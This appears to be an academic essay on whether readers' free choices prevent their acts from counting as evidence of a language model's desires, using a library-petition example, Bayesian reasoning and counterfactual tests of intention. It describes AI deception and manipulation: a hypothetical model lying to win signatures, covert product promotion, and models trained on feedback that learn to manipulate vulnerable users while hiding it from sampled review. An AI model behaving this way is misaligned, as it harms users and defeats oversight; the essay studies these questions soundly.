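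Severe vulnerability is the clearest threat to free choice. Hart and Honoré's idea of incapacity was narrow, but in *Corr* the House of Lords accepted that depression could make a decision less than fully voluntary. The same could be true of someone who asks a chatbot for advice during a breakdown, though most users are nowhere near that state.

The evidence on flattery is less clear. In Sharma and colleagues' study, models most often encouraged distorted beliefs by agreeing enthusiastically with what the user already thought. Luettgau and colleagues found that people were more likely to report following advice when the model had flattered them more, but they had not set out to test this and cannot say that the flattery was the reason.

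Hart and Honoré's list does not include flattery. A woman who signs a petition because a chatbot praised her public spirit is acting from her own motive, even if a slightly vain one. But flattery can mislead. If a model tells a man that his evidence *proves* his colleagues are spying on him, and he resigns, his decision is defective because it rests on a false belief. The pleasure of being agreed with only helps explain why he accepted that belief.

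Emotional dependence is harder to classify. Sharma and colleagues describe users who treated the model as a master and asked its permission for basic decisions. If one of them signed a petition because she was afraid of disappointing the model, her position would be a little like that of someone under threat, though nobody had threatened her. But the researchers also point out that deferring to somebody is not disempowering in itself. Patients defer to doctors, often wisely. Someone has to judge how hard it would be for this user to say no, which is the sort of value judgement that Dray found throughout Hart and Honoré's list.

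### Deliberate choices

A person who is well informed and under no pressure can still follow a chatbot's suggestion without thinking about it. However, some evidence suggests that readers weigh what they are told. In *A phenomenon of AI-conformity* (2026), a model's recommendations on moral dilemmas had about as much influence as social pressure from other people, but only when the model gave its reasons. *Tailored to you* (2026) cites an experiment by Landes and colleagues in which people seldom adopted moral advice that came with a bad justification.

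Luettgau and colleagues' results are less reassuring. More than 60% of participants said they had followed AI advice even when the stakes were high or the problem was serious. They may have thought hard about this advice and found it good, but the researchers suspect that people are not adjusting their reliance on AI to the possible consequences.

The petition trials give some reason to doubt that readers act on a model's reasons. Hackenburg and colleagues compared eight strategies for getting people to sign. Giving facts about the issue was the least effective, but still raised signing by 16.2 points. Helping people plan exactly when and how they would act raised it by 21.2 points, and letting the model combine all the strategies raised it by 23.7. People in the groups that reported learning the most were no more likely to sign.

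They may still have signed deliberately. Most of the effect was on people who already supported the petition, and many of them may have thought about it long before and needed only a push. Such people act on reasons they had before the conversation, so the woman in the library example, who signs for reasons the model gave her, may be less typical than she seems.

People can also act on AI text with very little deliberation. Sharma and colleagues describe users who repeatedly asked the model what to write to a romantic partner. The model supplied the exact words, the emojis and the number of hours to wait, and the users appeared to send the messages unchanged. Some later regretted it and felt the messages had not really come from them.

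A user like this chooses whether to send a message, but the model has determined its wording. If one phrase wounds her partner, her free choice explains how the phrase reached him, but not why the message contained it instead of a kinder one. Even if her decision broke the causal chain between the model and the sending of the message, it would be odd to say that it also broke the chain between the model and the wording.

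Other people carry out a system's instructions because it is their job. A warehouse worker, for example, may have to fetch whatever item a screen shows. He knows what he is doing and could refuse, but refusing would breach a duty to his employer and perhaps put his wages at risk. Hart and Honoré would not consider his act fully voluntary, so it would not break the causal chain. The more employers require staff to follow AI systems, the fewer of the resulting acts step 3 will cover.

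Outside such workplaces, most readers probably meet all three conditions most of the time. They are not in crisis, nobody is pressuring them, and any errors in the text are often irrelevant to their choices. This helps the argument from intervening choice, because step 3 then applies to many choices. The argument runs into trouble when those choices are compared with the exceptions.

### The honest adviser and the deceiver

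Suppose a model reliably tries to get people to sign library petitions, and it talks to a woman in each of two towns. In Ashby, the council plans to close the library on Saturdays. The model tells the woman there, who thinks it over and signs. The model knows that the council in Brook has no such plan, but it tells the woman there that it does. She cares just as much about her library, and she also signs. If either woman had raised a doubt, the model would have looked for another way to persuade her.

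The decision in Brook rested on a lie, so it did not break the causal chain. The model caused that signature, which can therefore be evidence of what the model wanted. The woman in Ashby made a free and informed choice. Under step 3, her choice broke the chain, and under step 5, her signature is no evidence that the model wanted it.

This result is awkward because the model and its disposition are the same in both towns. On Stalnaker's theory, it desires both signatures or neither. The towns differ only in that the truth was enough to persuade someone in Ashby. If we accepted the argument, the success of a model that never lied would never count as evidence of what it desired, however hard it pushed a cause.

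The result is even stranger if we change the Ashby case slightly. Suppose the council dropped its plan an hour before the conversation, and neither the model nor the woman has heard. The model sends the same honest message. But the woman now lacks a fact that matters to her decision, so the decision no longer breaks the chain, and her signature becomes possible evidence of what the model wanted. Yet a council vote that the model knows nothing about can hardly affect what the model wanted.

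The best reply is that deception is evidence of an aim. A true statement about the library needs little explanation, since the woman asked about the petition and the closure was the most relevant thing to mention. But people don't usually invent a council's plans for no reason, so the most natural explanation for a lie is that the liar wanted the hearer to do something. It would then be right to learn more from the signature in Brook than from the one in Ashby.

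Much of this is true, and it fits Blomberg's remark that a lie is good evidence of ill will and control. But the evidence comes from the lie, and the unbroken chain adds nothing. If the woman in Brook had seen through the story and refused to sign, the lie would have been just as revealing, although the model would not have brought about a signature. In the case of the outdated news, the chain is unbroken but there is no lie, and the message reveals no more than it did before. The reply is therefore a reason to examine how a model chooses its words, whether or not the reader's choice was free.

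It also needs care when applied to language models, because they often say false things without any apparent purpose. In the trials on political opinions, false claims became more common as the models made more claims overall, and Hackenburg and colleagues found some evidence that the false claims were a by-product of persuasion rather than a means of it. One false statement about a library would be weak evidence of a purpose. The evidence would be stronger if the model invented closures only in towns where the truth would not persuade people to sign.

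An honest persuader can similarly reveal its aim by which truths it mentions and which it leaves out. Salvi and colleagues' experiment shows that this aim can be visible in what readers choose. The researchers picked the sponsored books at random, so without any promotion about 20% of people would have chosen one. When the chatbot promoted these books openly, with labels and a warning, 55.5% did. When it was told to hide what it was doing, 40.7% did, perhaps because it had to push less hard to avoid being noticed.

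Someone who saw only the list of chosen books would therefore have found it easier to work out what the *open* chatbot was promoting. Yet its customers made the better-informed choices, which are the ones we ignore under step 5. The researchers told both chatbots what to promote, so we can learn from the figures what each chatbot was steering people towards, but not whether it wanted them to choose it.

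## What outcomes reached through readers show about a model's desires

Even if steps 3 and 4 are correct, and the woman's free decision means the model did not bring about her signature on the library petition, step 5 does not follow. Her signature can still be evidence that the model wanted it, because anything more likely to happen if a desire exists than if it doesn't is evidence of the desire, whoever brings it about. When a doctor prescribes nicotine patches for a man, the prescription is evidence that he wants to stop smoking, even though the decision was entirely the doctor's.

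### Desires that produce nothing

Step 5 is appealing largely because the words "bring it about" are central to the theory of desire. But Stalnaker's definition concerns what an agent's actions would tend to bring about if its beliefs were true, so an agent can meet it without ever having brought anything about.

Pineda-Oliva (2021) refines this account in *Defending the motivational theory of desire*. In his version, someone desires a thing if she is disposed to do what would tend to produce it, provided that her beliefs, perceptions and memories about where to find it or how to get it are correct. This covers desires that a person sees no way to satisfy. Someone can want cooler weather and do nothing about it, as long as she would try to lower the temperature if she came to believe that she could.

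Criminal law treats intention similarly. Ashton's *Definitions of intent suitable for algorithms* (2021) explains that a person in England can be guilty of attempted murder even if the intended victim was already dead, because courts judge an attempt by what the accused believed the facts to be.

So a break in the actual causal chain can't show that a model lacks a desire. A defender of step 5 could accept this, since the step is only the claim that the signature is no evidence *for* the desire. But the dispositional theory doesn't support that claim either, because it makes a desire depend on what the model's text would tend to do, and the woman's signature may be evidence of that even if her decision broke the chain.

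### How much a reader's choice weakens the evidence

A more modest version of the argument is much easier to defend. In this version, a reader's choice only weakens the evidence that an outcome provides about a model's desires, because people often act for reasons that have nothing to do with the model.

Some made-up numbers show how this works. Let D be the hypothesis that the model wants signatures, and suppose we give it a probability of 0.1 before looking at any evidence. Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for updating probabilities, gives the probability of D once we observe an outcome O:

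P(D | O) = P(D) × P(O | D) / [P(D) × P(O | D) + P(not D) × P(O | not D)]

If the model can fill in the petition's web form itself, the probability of a signature might be 0.9 if the model wants one and 0.1 if it doesn't. A signature then raises the probability that the model wants one from 0.1 to 0.09 / (0.09 + 0.09), or 0.5. If a reader has to sign, the probability of a signature might be only 0.5 if the model wants one, because some readers refuse, and as high as 0.3 if it doesn't, because some would sign anyway. A signature then raises the probability that the model wants one from 0.1 to only 0.05 / (0.05 + 0.27), or about 0.16.

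The table adds two other sorts of reader:

| How the signature comes about | Probability if the model wants it | Probability if it doesn't | Probability of the desire afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model fills in the form | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| An ordinary reader signs | 0.5 | 0.3 | About 0.16 |
| A reader signs who would almost never do so unprompted | 0.05 | 0.005 | About 0.53 |
| A reader signs who signs everything | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.1 |

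The strength of the evidence depends on the ratio between the two probabilities, not on how likely the signature was. The reader in the third row chooses as freely as anyone else and will almost certainly refuse, but if she signs, her signature is slightly better evidence than a form the model filled in itself. In the last row, the signature is worthless as evidence because the model's text makes no difference to whether the reader signs.

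Outcomes are therefore weaker evidence of a model's desires when the step between its text and the outcome is unreliable, whether or not that step involves a free choice. A robot with a faulty arm would weaken the evidence, since it would sometimes fail to press the button and sometimes press it by accident. A reader who freely follows all good advice might hardly weaken it.

Many pieces of weak evidence can also combine into strong evidence. Suppose 100 people talk to the model and 50 of them sign. If their decisions are independent given whether the model has the desire, each signature multiplies the odds of D by 0.5/0.3 and each refusal multiplies them by 0.5/0.7. Together, the 100 decisions raise the probability of D from 0.1 to more than 0.99.

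That result depends on the assumption that only a desire could raise the rate of signing from 30% to 50%. A popular petition could also raise it, which is why the trials of persuasion needed control groups. A control group can show that the model's text made the difference, but not why the model wrote it. In the experiment on e-book sales, for example, the chatbot steered people towards sponsored books because the researchers had told it to.

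### When we can read the text

People investigating a chatbot usually have the conversation as well as the outcome. If a desire can affect the outcome only by affecting what the model writes, then the outcome provides no further evidence about that desire to someone who already knows the text.

To see why, let D be the desire, T the text, and O the outcome, here a signature. If the desire works only through the text, then once we know T, the probability of a signature is the same with or without the desire, so P(O | T, D) = P(O | T). By Bayes' theorem, P(D | T, O) = P(D | T) × P(O | T, D) / P(O | T). Since P(O | T, D) and P(O | T) are equal, they cancel, leaving P(D | T). In the usual terminology, the text *screens off* the outcome from the desire.

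To illustrate this with the earlier numbers, suppose the model writes a strong appeal with probability 0.9 if it wants signatures and 0.1 if it doesn't, and otherwise writes a neutral summary. Suppose also that readers sign after 52.5% of the appeals and 27.5% of the summaries. These figures give the probabilities of 0.5 and 0.3 in the table. Someone who learns only that a reader signed will raise the probability of the desire from 0.1 to about 0.16. Someone who sees a strong appeal will raise it to 0.5, and learning whether the reader signed won't change it further.

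This is the best argument for ignoring what readers do, and it gives step 5 some practical support. But it applies equally when there is no reader. If we know exactly which commands a model sent to a robotic arm, learning whether the arm then dropped the crisps doesn't change our view of the model's aims. An outcome that adds nothing to a transcript can also still be good evidence for someone who has no transcript, such as a librarian who sees only four hundred new names.

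Screening off has an important exception when outcomes reveal how persuasive a text is. Suppose that the model keeps mentioning the old clock in the library's reading room. This looks like a harmless quirk until records show that readers who hear about the clock are twice as likely to sign. We have now learned from the signatures that mentioning the clock works, so it seems less of an accident that the model chose to do it. Screening off fails here because facts about what persuades people influence both what a well-informed model writes and what its readers do. The exception would matter most if a model understood persuasion better than the people checking its transcripts.

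### When the user asked for help

People often come to a chatbot with an aim of their own. Suppose the woman had already decided to support the petition and asked the model for a leaflet to persuade her neighbours. It wrote one, she put it through their doors, and forty of them signed.

The forty signatures are evidence of what *she* wanted. If the model writes a good leaflet for anyone who asks, the signatures were about as likely whether or not it cared about the library, as in the last row of the table. Reading the leaflet wouldn't tell us much about the model's desires either, because her request explains why it is persuasive. The neighbours' freedom doesn't matter here, because a train ticket that the model booked at her request, without involving anybody else, would also be evidence of what she wanted.

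A second request could separate the two aims. Suppose another resident, who wants the money spent on roads, asks for a leaflet against Saturday opening. If the model writes an equally good one, the outcomes follow the users' aims, and we have no reason to think that the model wants the library open or closed. We may have some reason to think that it wants to please users, a stable aim that Goldstein and Levinstein consider. If the second leaflet is noticeably weaker, the users' requests alone don't explain the outcomes. Departures from what a user asked for are therefore better evidence about a model's desires than successes are.

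If the model gave the user the idea in an earlier conversation, her request is a less complete explanation. We would then need to ask why the model suggested the idea, and her later request would be one more outcome reached through a reader.

### Why a verdict on causation cannot settle the intention

Step 5 has a further problem if we rely on courts or common sense to decide when a chain of causation has broken, because both consider the first person's intention. Courts follow the rule that intended consequences are never too remote, and Phillips and Shaw's participants agreed more strongly that a government had caused an attack if it had planned one.

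This reasoning is circular when applied to the model. Whether the woman's signature counts as evidence depends on whether her decision broke the chain, which depends on whether the model intended her to sign. But the model's intention is what we hoped to learn about from the signature. People will therefore count the signature or set it aside according to what they already think the model intended, and either way they will see no reason to change their minds.

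We can't work out both answers together, because that would take two observations and we have only one, the signature. The judgement that the chain held follows partly from what we assume about the model, so it can't add to the evidence for that assumption.

The defender can avoid the circularity with a rule that ignores intention, such as Lord Bingham's in *Kennedy*. But such a rule leads to the awkward result about the two towns, in which a model with a single disposition reveals its desire when it deceives readers but never when it persuades them honestly.

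### One signature and two dispositions

Perhaps step 5 is attractive because the signature is the woman's. It shows what she wanted, so it seems that it can't also show what the model wanted.

A single event often manifests more than one disposition. When sugar dissolves in tea, the event manifests both the sugar's solubility and the tea's capacity to dissolve things. The philosopher C. B. Martin called such pairs *reciprocal disposition partners* and held that manifestations are always produced jointly by such partners. In the same way, a signature could manifest both the woman's readiness to act on good reasons and the model's disposition to supply them. If she weren't disposed to respond to reasons, the model could not have a disposition to persuade her with them.

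It is less clear that a desire's manifestation is the outcome. Pineda-Oliva treats the satisfaction of a desire as its manifestation, which would make the signature a manifestation of the model's desire. *Getting what you want* (Grant and Phillips-Brown 2019) quotes John Hyman, who locates the manifestation in "behaviour aimed at satisfying the desire". On Hyman's view, the model has manifested any desire it has by the time it finishes writing. That fits well with the point about screening off, but it holds whether the next step is a free choice or a mechanical process. A man who posts a job application has manifested his desire for the job before the post office's machines sort the envelope and before anyone at the company opens it.

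Grant and Phillips-Brown's own subject is what it takes to satisfy a desire. In their main example, Millie is eating a biscuit and wants to drink milk, but the only milk in the fridge is sour. She isn't disposed to drink it, although she knows that doing so would be a way of drinking milk. Their argument runs as follows:

1. If sour milk would satisfy Millie's desire as well as any other milk, she would be disposed to do whatever she believed would result in her drinking milk.
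2. She does want to drink milk.
3. She isn't disposed to drink the sour milk.
4. So she wants to drink milk, but only some ways of drinking it would satisfy her desire.

An obvious objection is that Millie is disposed to drink the sour milk but has a stronger desire not to be sick. Grant and Phillips-Brown reply that someone who longs for a Porsche but can't afford it sees something attractive in buying one, while Millie sees nothing attractive in drinking sour milk. They also offer a case without competing desires, in which Trina wants a tree in her garden to hide a neighbour's ugly statue, but only bonsais are available. She has nothing against bonsais, but she isn't disposed to plant one because it would be too small to hide the statue.

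If they are right, Stalnaker's definition needs a small correction, because wanting something disposes an agent to bring it about only in certain ways. A model might want signatures only from people who agree with the petition, much as a candidate may want only freely given votes. The woman's free choice would then be part of what the model wanted, and her signature would be better evidence of that desire than a forged one. A model's refusal to forge signatures also doesn't show that it has no interest in them. It may see forged signatures as Millie sees sour milk, or it may be tempted by them but have a stronger desire to be honest.

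### Whether the text would change

A single outcome can't distinguish these possibilities. Knowing what the model would have written if readers had been different would help more. A model that wants the signature should change its text when something else would work better, while one that merely has a habit of praising libraries should go on praising them.

In *Discovering Agents*, Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) use this idea to propose that agents are systems that would adapt their behaviour if their actions influenced the world in a different way. A rock blocking a pipe stops water, but it isn't an agent by this definition because it wouldn't change if the pipe were wider.

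Their main example is a mouse in the middle of three squares. It can go left or right, but the floor is icy, so it ends up where it meant to go with probability only 0.75. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9. Going right therefore gets the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7, and going left gets it with probability 0.3. If the experimenter moves the cheese so that it's usually on the left, and the mouse has a chance to learn this, the mouse will start going left. It will also change direction if the ice becomes so slippery that the mouse usually slides the wrong way.

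Kenton and colleagues can also tell what the mouse values for its own sake from what it values as a means. If the mouse's position stopped affecting its chances of getting cheese, the mouse would no longer adapt to changes in the ice, which shows that it valued the position only as a means. A tester could similarly tell the model that the council has promised to ignore the petition. If the model then stops asking for signatures, it wanted them for the library's sake. If it keeps asking, it either wants them for themselves or has some other aim, such as agreeing with the user.

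By this definition, many trained systems are not agents. If someone rewires a heater so that it cools the room, the thermostat will keep switching it on as before. But the thermostat's designers would have built it differently had they known about the rewiring, so the thermostat *together with the process that created it* counts as an agent. Kenton and colleagues say the same of most systems trained by reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards. The learned behaviour stops adapting once training ends, but training in a different environment would have produced different behaviour.

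A chatbot is a harder case. Its internal settings stay fixed during a conversation, but its text may change when the conversation includes information about new circumstances. Researchers can therefore test the chatbot itself by changing the text it is given.

### Guaranteeing the outcome in advance

*The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott et al., 2024) uses a related test to define intention. An agent intends an outcome of its action if another action would be just as good for the agent once it was guaranteed to cause the same outcome. Suppose Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money, and the fire destroys Alice's car. If Bob were sure to get the money anyway, he would have no reason to start the fire, so he intended to get the money. If the car were sure to burn anyway, he would still want to start the fire, so he did not intend to destroy it.

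The full definition covers people who act for several reasons, none of which would be enough alone, and agents who intend an outcome only in some circumstances. In one of Ward and colleagues' examples, a human is in the middle of the causal chain. A program recommends videos to a user who likes either comedy or drama, and it scores a point if the user watches. The user will watch any video that matches their taste or is addictive. If the program shows addictive videos, it intends the user to watch, because it would have no reason to show them if the user was going to watch regardless. If the user falls asleep with the app running, the program scores a point without having intended it, because nothing it did made any difference.

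The definition of intention applies whether or not the user chose freely. Ward and colleagues prove that an agent intends an outcome only if its decision is a cause of the outcome *in the agent's own model of the world*. So a language model could intend a user's free act even if noncausal libertarians are right that nothing causes free acts, provided that its model of the world represents advice as affecting what people do.

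Researchers can't easily inspect that picture, so Ward and colleagues add a version of the definition that relies only on behaviour. They fix an outcome and see whether the system does something different. They prove that the two versions agree for an agent that always does the best thing available and changes its behaviour only when it has something to gain. Their tests on OpenAI's GPT-4 included these:

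- A user who thought they were having a heart attack asked about chewing aspirin. GPT-4 told them to call for help and not to treat themselves. When the user added that an ambulance was on its way, it recommended aspirin. This suggests that it had intended the user to get medical help.
- Instructed to make a user say "banana", GPT-4 hinted at a long yellow fruit. It stopped when the user mentioned bananas unprompted, but it carried on when the user mentioned apples.
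- GPT-4 translated French instructions for making an explosive. When the user added that they already knew how to make it, the model refused. Read naively, the test implies that GPT-4 had intended to teach the user to make explosives.

The last result shows how the method can go wrong. The added sentence was meant to guarantee one outcome, but it also named the explosive. This may have alerted the model to what it was translating or made it give more weight to harmlessness. Ward and colleagues acknowledge both possibilities.

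A test on the petition would face a similar difficulty. We could tell the model that the woman has already signed and see whether it stops recommending the petition. This fits the principle, defended by Pineda-Oliva, that a desire usually ends once the person believes that what they wanted has happened. But a model with no desire for signatures would stop too, because there is no point in advising someone to do what she has already done.

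A more useful test would make getting the signature conflict with giving a good answer. Suppose the model learns that a reader will sign only if it leaves out the cost of Saturday opening, which a good answer to her question would include. If the model leaves the cost out for her but includes it for readers who would sign either way, the difference is hard to explain except by an interest in the signature. The readers choose freely in every version, and the evidence comes from how the model's text depends on their choices.

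One such experiment would still prove little, because models are so sensitive to small changes in a prompt. Friedman and Duede therefore want researchers to test for desires across many varied situations. They also doubt methods that look inside a model, because of cases such as a program that seemed to detect whether a model represented a sentence as true but failed on sentences with negations.

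Internal methods could still help with the problem of added sentences. Goldstein and Levinstein describe research on a model trained on Othello moves. The researchers identified the internal activity that represented each square of the board, edited it, and checked whether the model's next move changed to suit the altered board. If researchers could locate a chatbot's estimate of how likely a reader is to sign, they could change that estimate without adding sentences to the conversation.

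### Why formal definitions omit intervening acts

Ashton drew up definitions of intention for algorithms from English and American criminal law, and considered the doctrine of novus actus interveniens but left it out. Ashton's reason is that the doctrine is difficult to treat in a causal framework, where someone else's voluntary act is one more event with causes and effects, and it is unclear why it should cancel the contribution of an earlier event. Ashton also cites the philosopher Alex Kaiserman's view that the doctrine makes the law on manipulation and on helping others commit crimes unsatisfactory.

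In Ashton's definition, an agent directly intends a result by an action if it meets four conditions:

- **Free agency.** It could have done something else.
- **Knowledge.** It can observe or infer the result.
- **Foreseeable causality.** By its own estimate, the action can cause the result.
- **Aim.** Either it aims at the result, or it had an alternative that it expected to be less likely to cause the result.

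The definition does not depend on whether the result happens, and Ashton explicitly requires that intention not depend on success. The definition could therefore apply to a model as soon as it finishes writing, before any reader has made a decision.

The second half of the last condition is too broad, though. Long advice about a petition makes the woman more likely to miss her bus, and the model could have written something shorter. Under this condition, if the model could foresee the effect, it intended her to miss the bus. Ashton defends the condition as a reflection of how courts infer aims from conduct, and it is sensible when someone fires a gun at a person's head. But as a test of what a model wants, it counts nearly every foreseeable side effect as intended. Ward and colleagues' definition avoids this, because the model would have no reason to write anything else if she were guaranteed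 to miss the bus anyway.

### Offering models what they seem to prefer

Researchers have also tested whether models will work for outcomes they say they prefer. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, describe the experiments behind *Do LLMs Have Desires?*. They first asked seven models to choose between many pairs of outcomes, such as saving different numbers of people from various countries or adopting different policies. The choices were consistent enough that a ranking built from some of a model's choices predicted its other choices with an average accuracy of 94%.

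The models then wrote essays, summaries of grant proposals and reports on technical failures, and translated Chinese texts into English. The prompt described a competition in which a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the model's entry won. That outcome came from either the top or the bottom third of the model's ranking. Other language models then judged which of two entries was better, without being told what was at stake.

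Zhou and Ackerman made three further comparisons to check that the models could do better or worse work and that the judges would notice. They ran each comparison on 28 combinations of model and task.

| Difference between the two prompts | How often the judges preferred the first entry | Combinations with a reliable improvement |
|---|---|---|
| A preferred outcome, against a dispreferred one | 51.2% | 0 of 28 |
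| An appeal to make the greatest possible effort, against no appeal | 76.8% | 25 of 28 |
| "You are world-class" at the task, against "you are skilled" | 61.2% | 10 of 28 |
| A harmful cause, against no cause | 40.5% | Not applicable: entries got worse |

So the models wrote better essays when told to try harder, but not to obtain outcomes they had said they preferred. On the dispositional theory, a model that wants an outcome and believes a better essay would help bring it about should be disposed to write a better essay. The result therefore counts against the models having wanted those outcomes.

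The word "believes" matters here because the models may not have believed in the sponsor. Zhou and Ackerman point out that the harmful causes, which appeared in similar prompts, did affect the work. This shows that the models noticed the stated consequences. It is weaker evidence that they believed them, because safety training might make a model write worse whenever a prompt mentions something terrible. The result about harmful causes is also an example of models falling short of what they were asked to do.

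In the imagined competition, the sponsor would pay only if the judges chose the model's entry, so intervening choices stood between the text and every outcome. If the models had written better essays for the outcomes they preferred, it would have been strange to dismiss the result because a judge and a sponsor still had to decide. The experiment measured the text, so it could test for a desire without any of the outcomes happening.

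The results leave open the possibility that models have desires of some kind. Zhou and Ackerman cite a study by Slama and colleagues in which models' preferences predicted which donations they advised people to make and which requests they refused. The preferences had mixed effects or none on how well the models did a task. The petition case depends on advice, so a model might steer readers towards what it prefers without working harder for it.

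*Motivation in Large Language Models* (2026) compares models' self-reported motivation to do various tasks with the tasks they choose, the effort they make and how well they perform. But a report of high motivation may just reflect a model's prediction that it will do the task well. Zhou and Ackerman avoided this problem by keeping the task the same and changing only the consequences of success.

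### Training on readers' approval

Readers' choices can also shape a model before anyone tests it. Companies collect ratings from users, such as a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, and can train models to write the kind of text that users rate highly. A reader's free choice of rating then becomes a cause of what the model writes to later readers.

In 2024, Marcus Williams, Micah Carroll and colleagues trained language models on feedback from simulated users. The models learned to manipulate users into giving good ratings. When only 2% of users were vulnerable, models could learn to recognise those users and manipulate them while behaving well with everyone else. Someone who read a random sample of the conversations could easily have missed the problem. But a counterfactual test checks for this pattern, in which the text changes according to how each reader would respond.

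The simulated users were a limitation, but ratings from real users have had related effects. In 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o within days because the model had become too flattering. The company said that a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had probably contributed. Sharma and colleagues found that Claude's users gave higher approval ratings to conversations with more potential to disempower them. Training on such ratings without correction would therefore tend to encourage those conversations.

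These results fit Kenton and colleagues' point about thermostats. A finished model may have a fixed habit of flattering people and be unable to adapt if flattery stopped working. The training process does adapt, because it would have produced different habits if users had rated flattery badly. If the model's habit is fixed, it is more accurate to say that the model and its training together aim at approval than that the model alone does.

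A theory of desire based on learning leads to a slightly different answer. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Timothy Schroeder holds that an organism desires something if it uses representations of that thing to drive learning from rewards. Ratings drive learning when a company trains a model on them, but the company's software uses the ratings, and a model that has stopped learning uses nothing in this way. So on Schroeder's theory, the finished model may desire nothing, even if it is very good at getting people's approval.

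Even on the dispositional theory, a model trained in this way would be disposed to win approval, which is different from wanting people to sign petitions. The two usually go together, because a reader who likes the advice may both rate it well and follow it. To separate them, a tester could describe one reader who enjoys hearing about the library but never signs anything, and another who signs when nagged but then complains about it. A model that wants approval should tell the first reader about the library and leave the second alone, while a model that wants signatures should nag the second.
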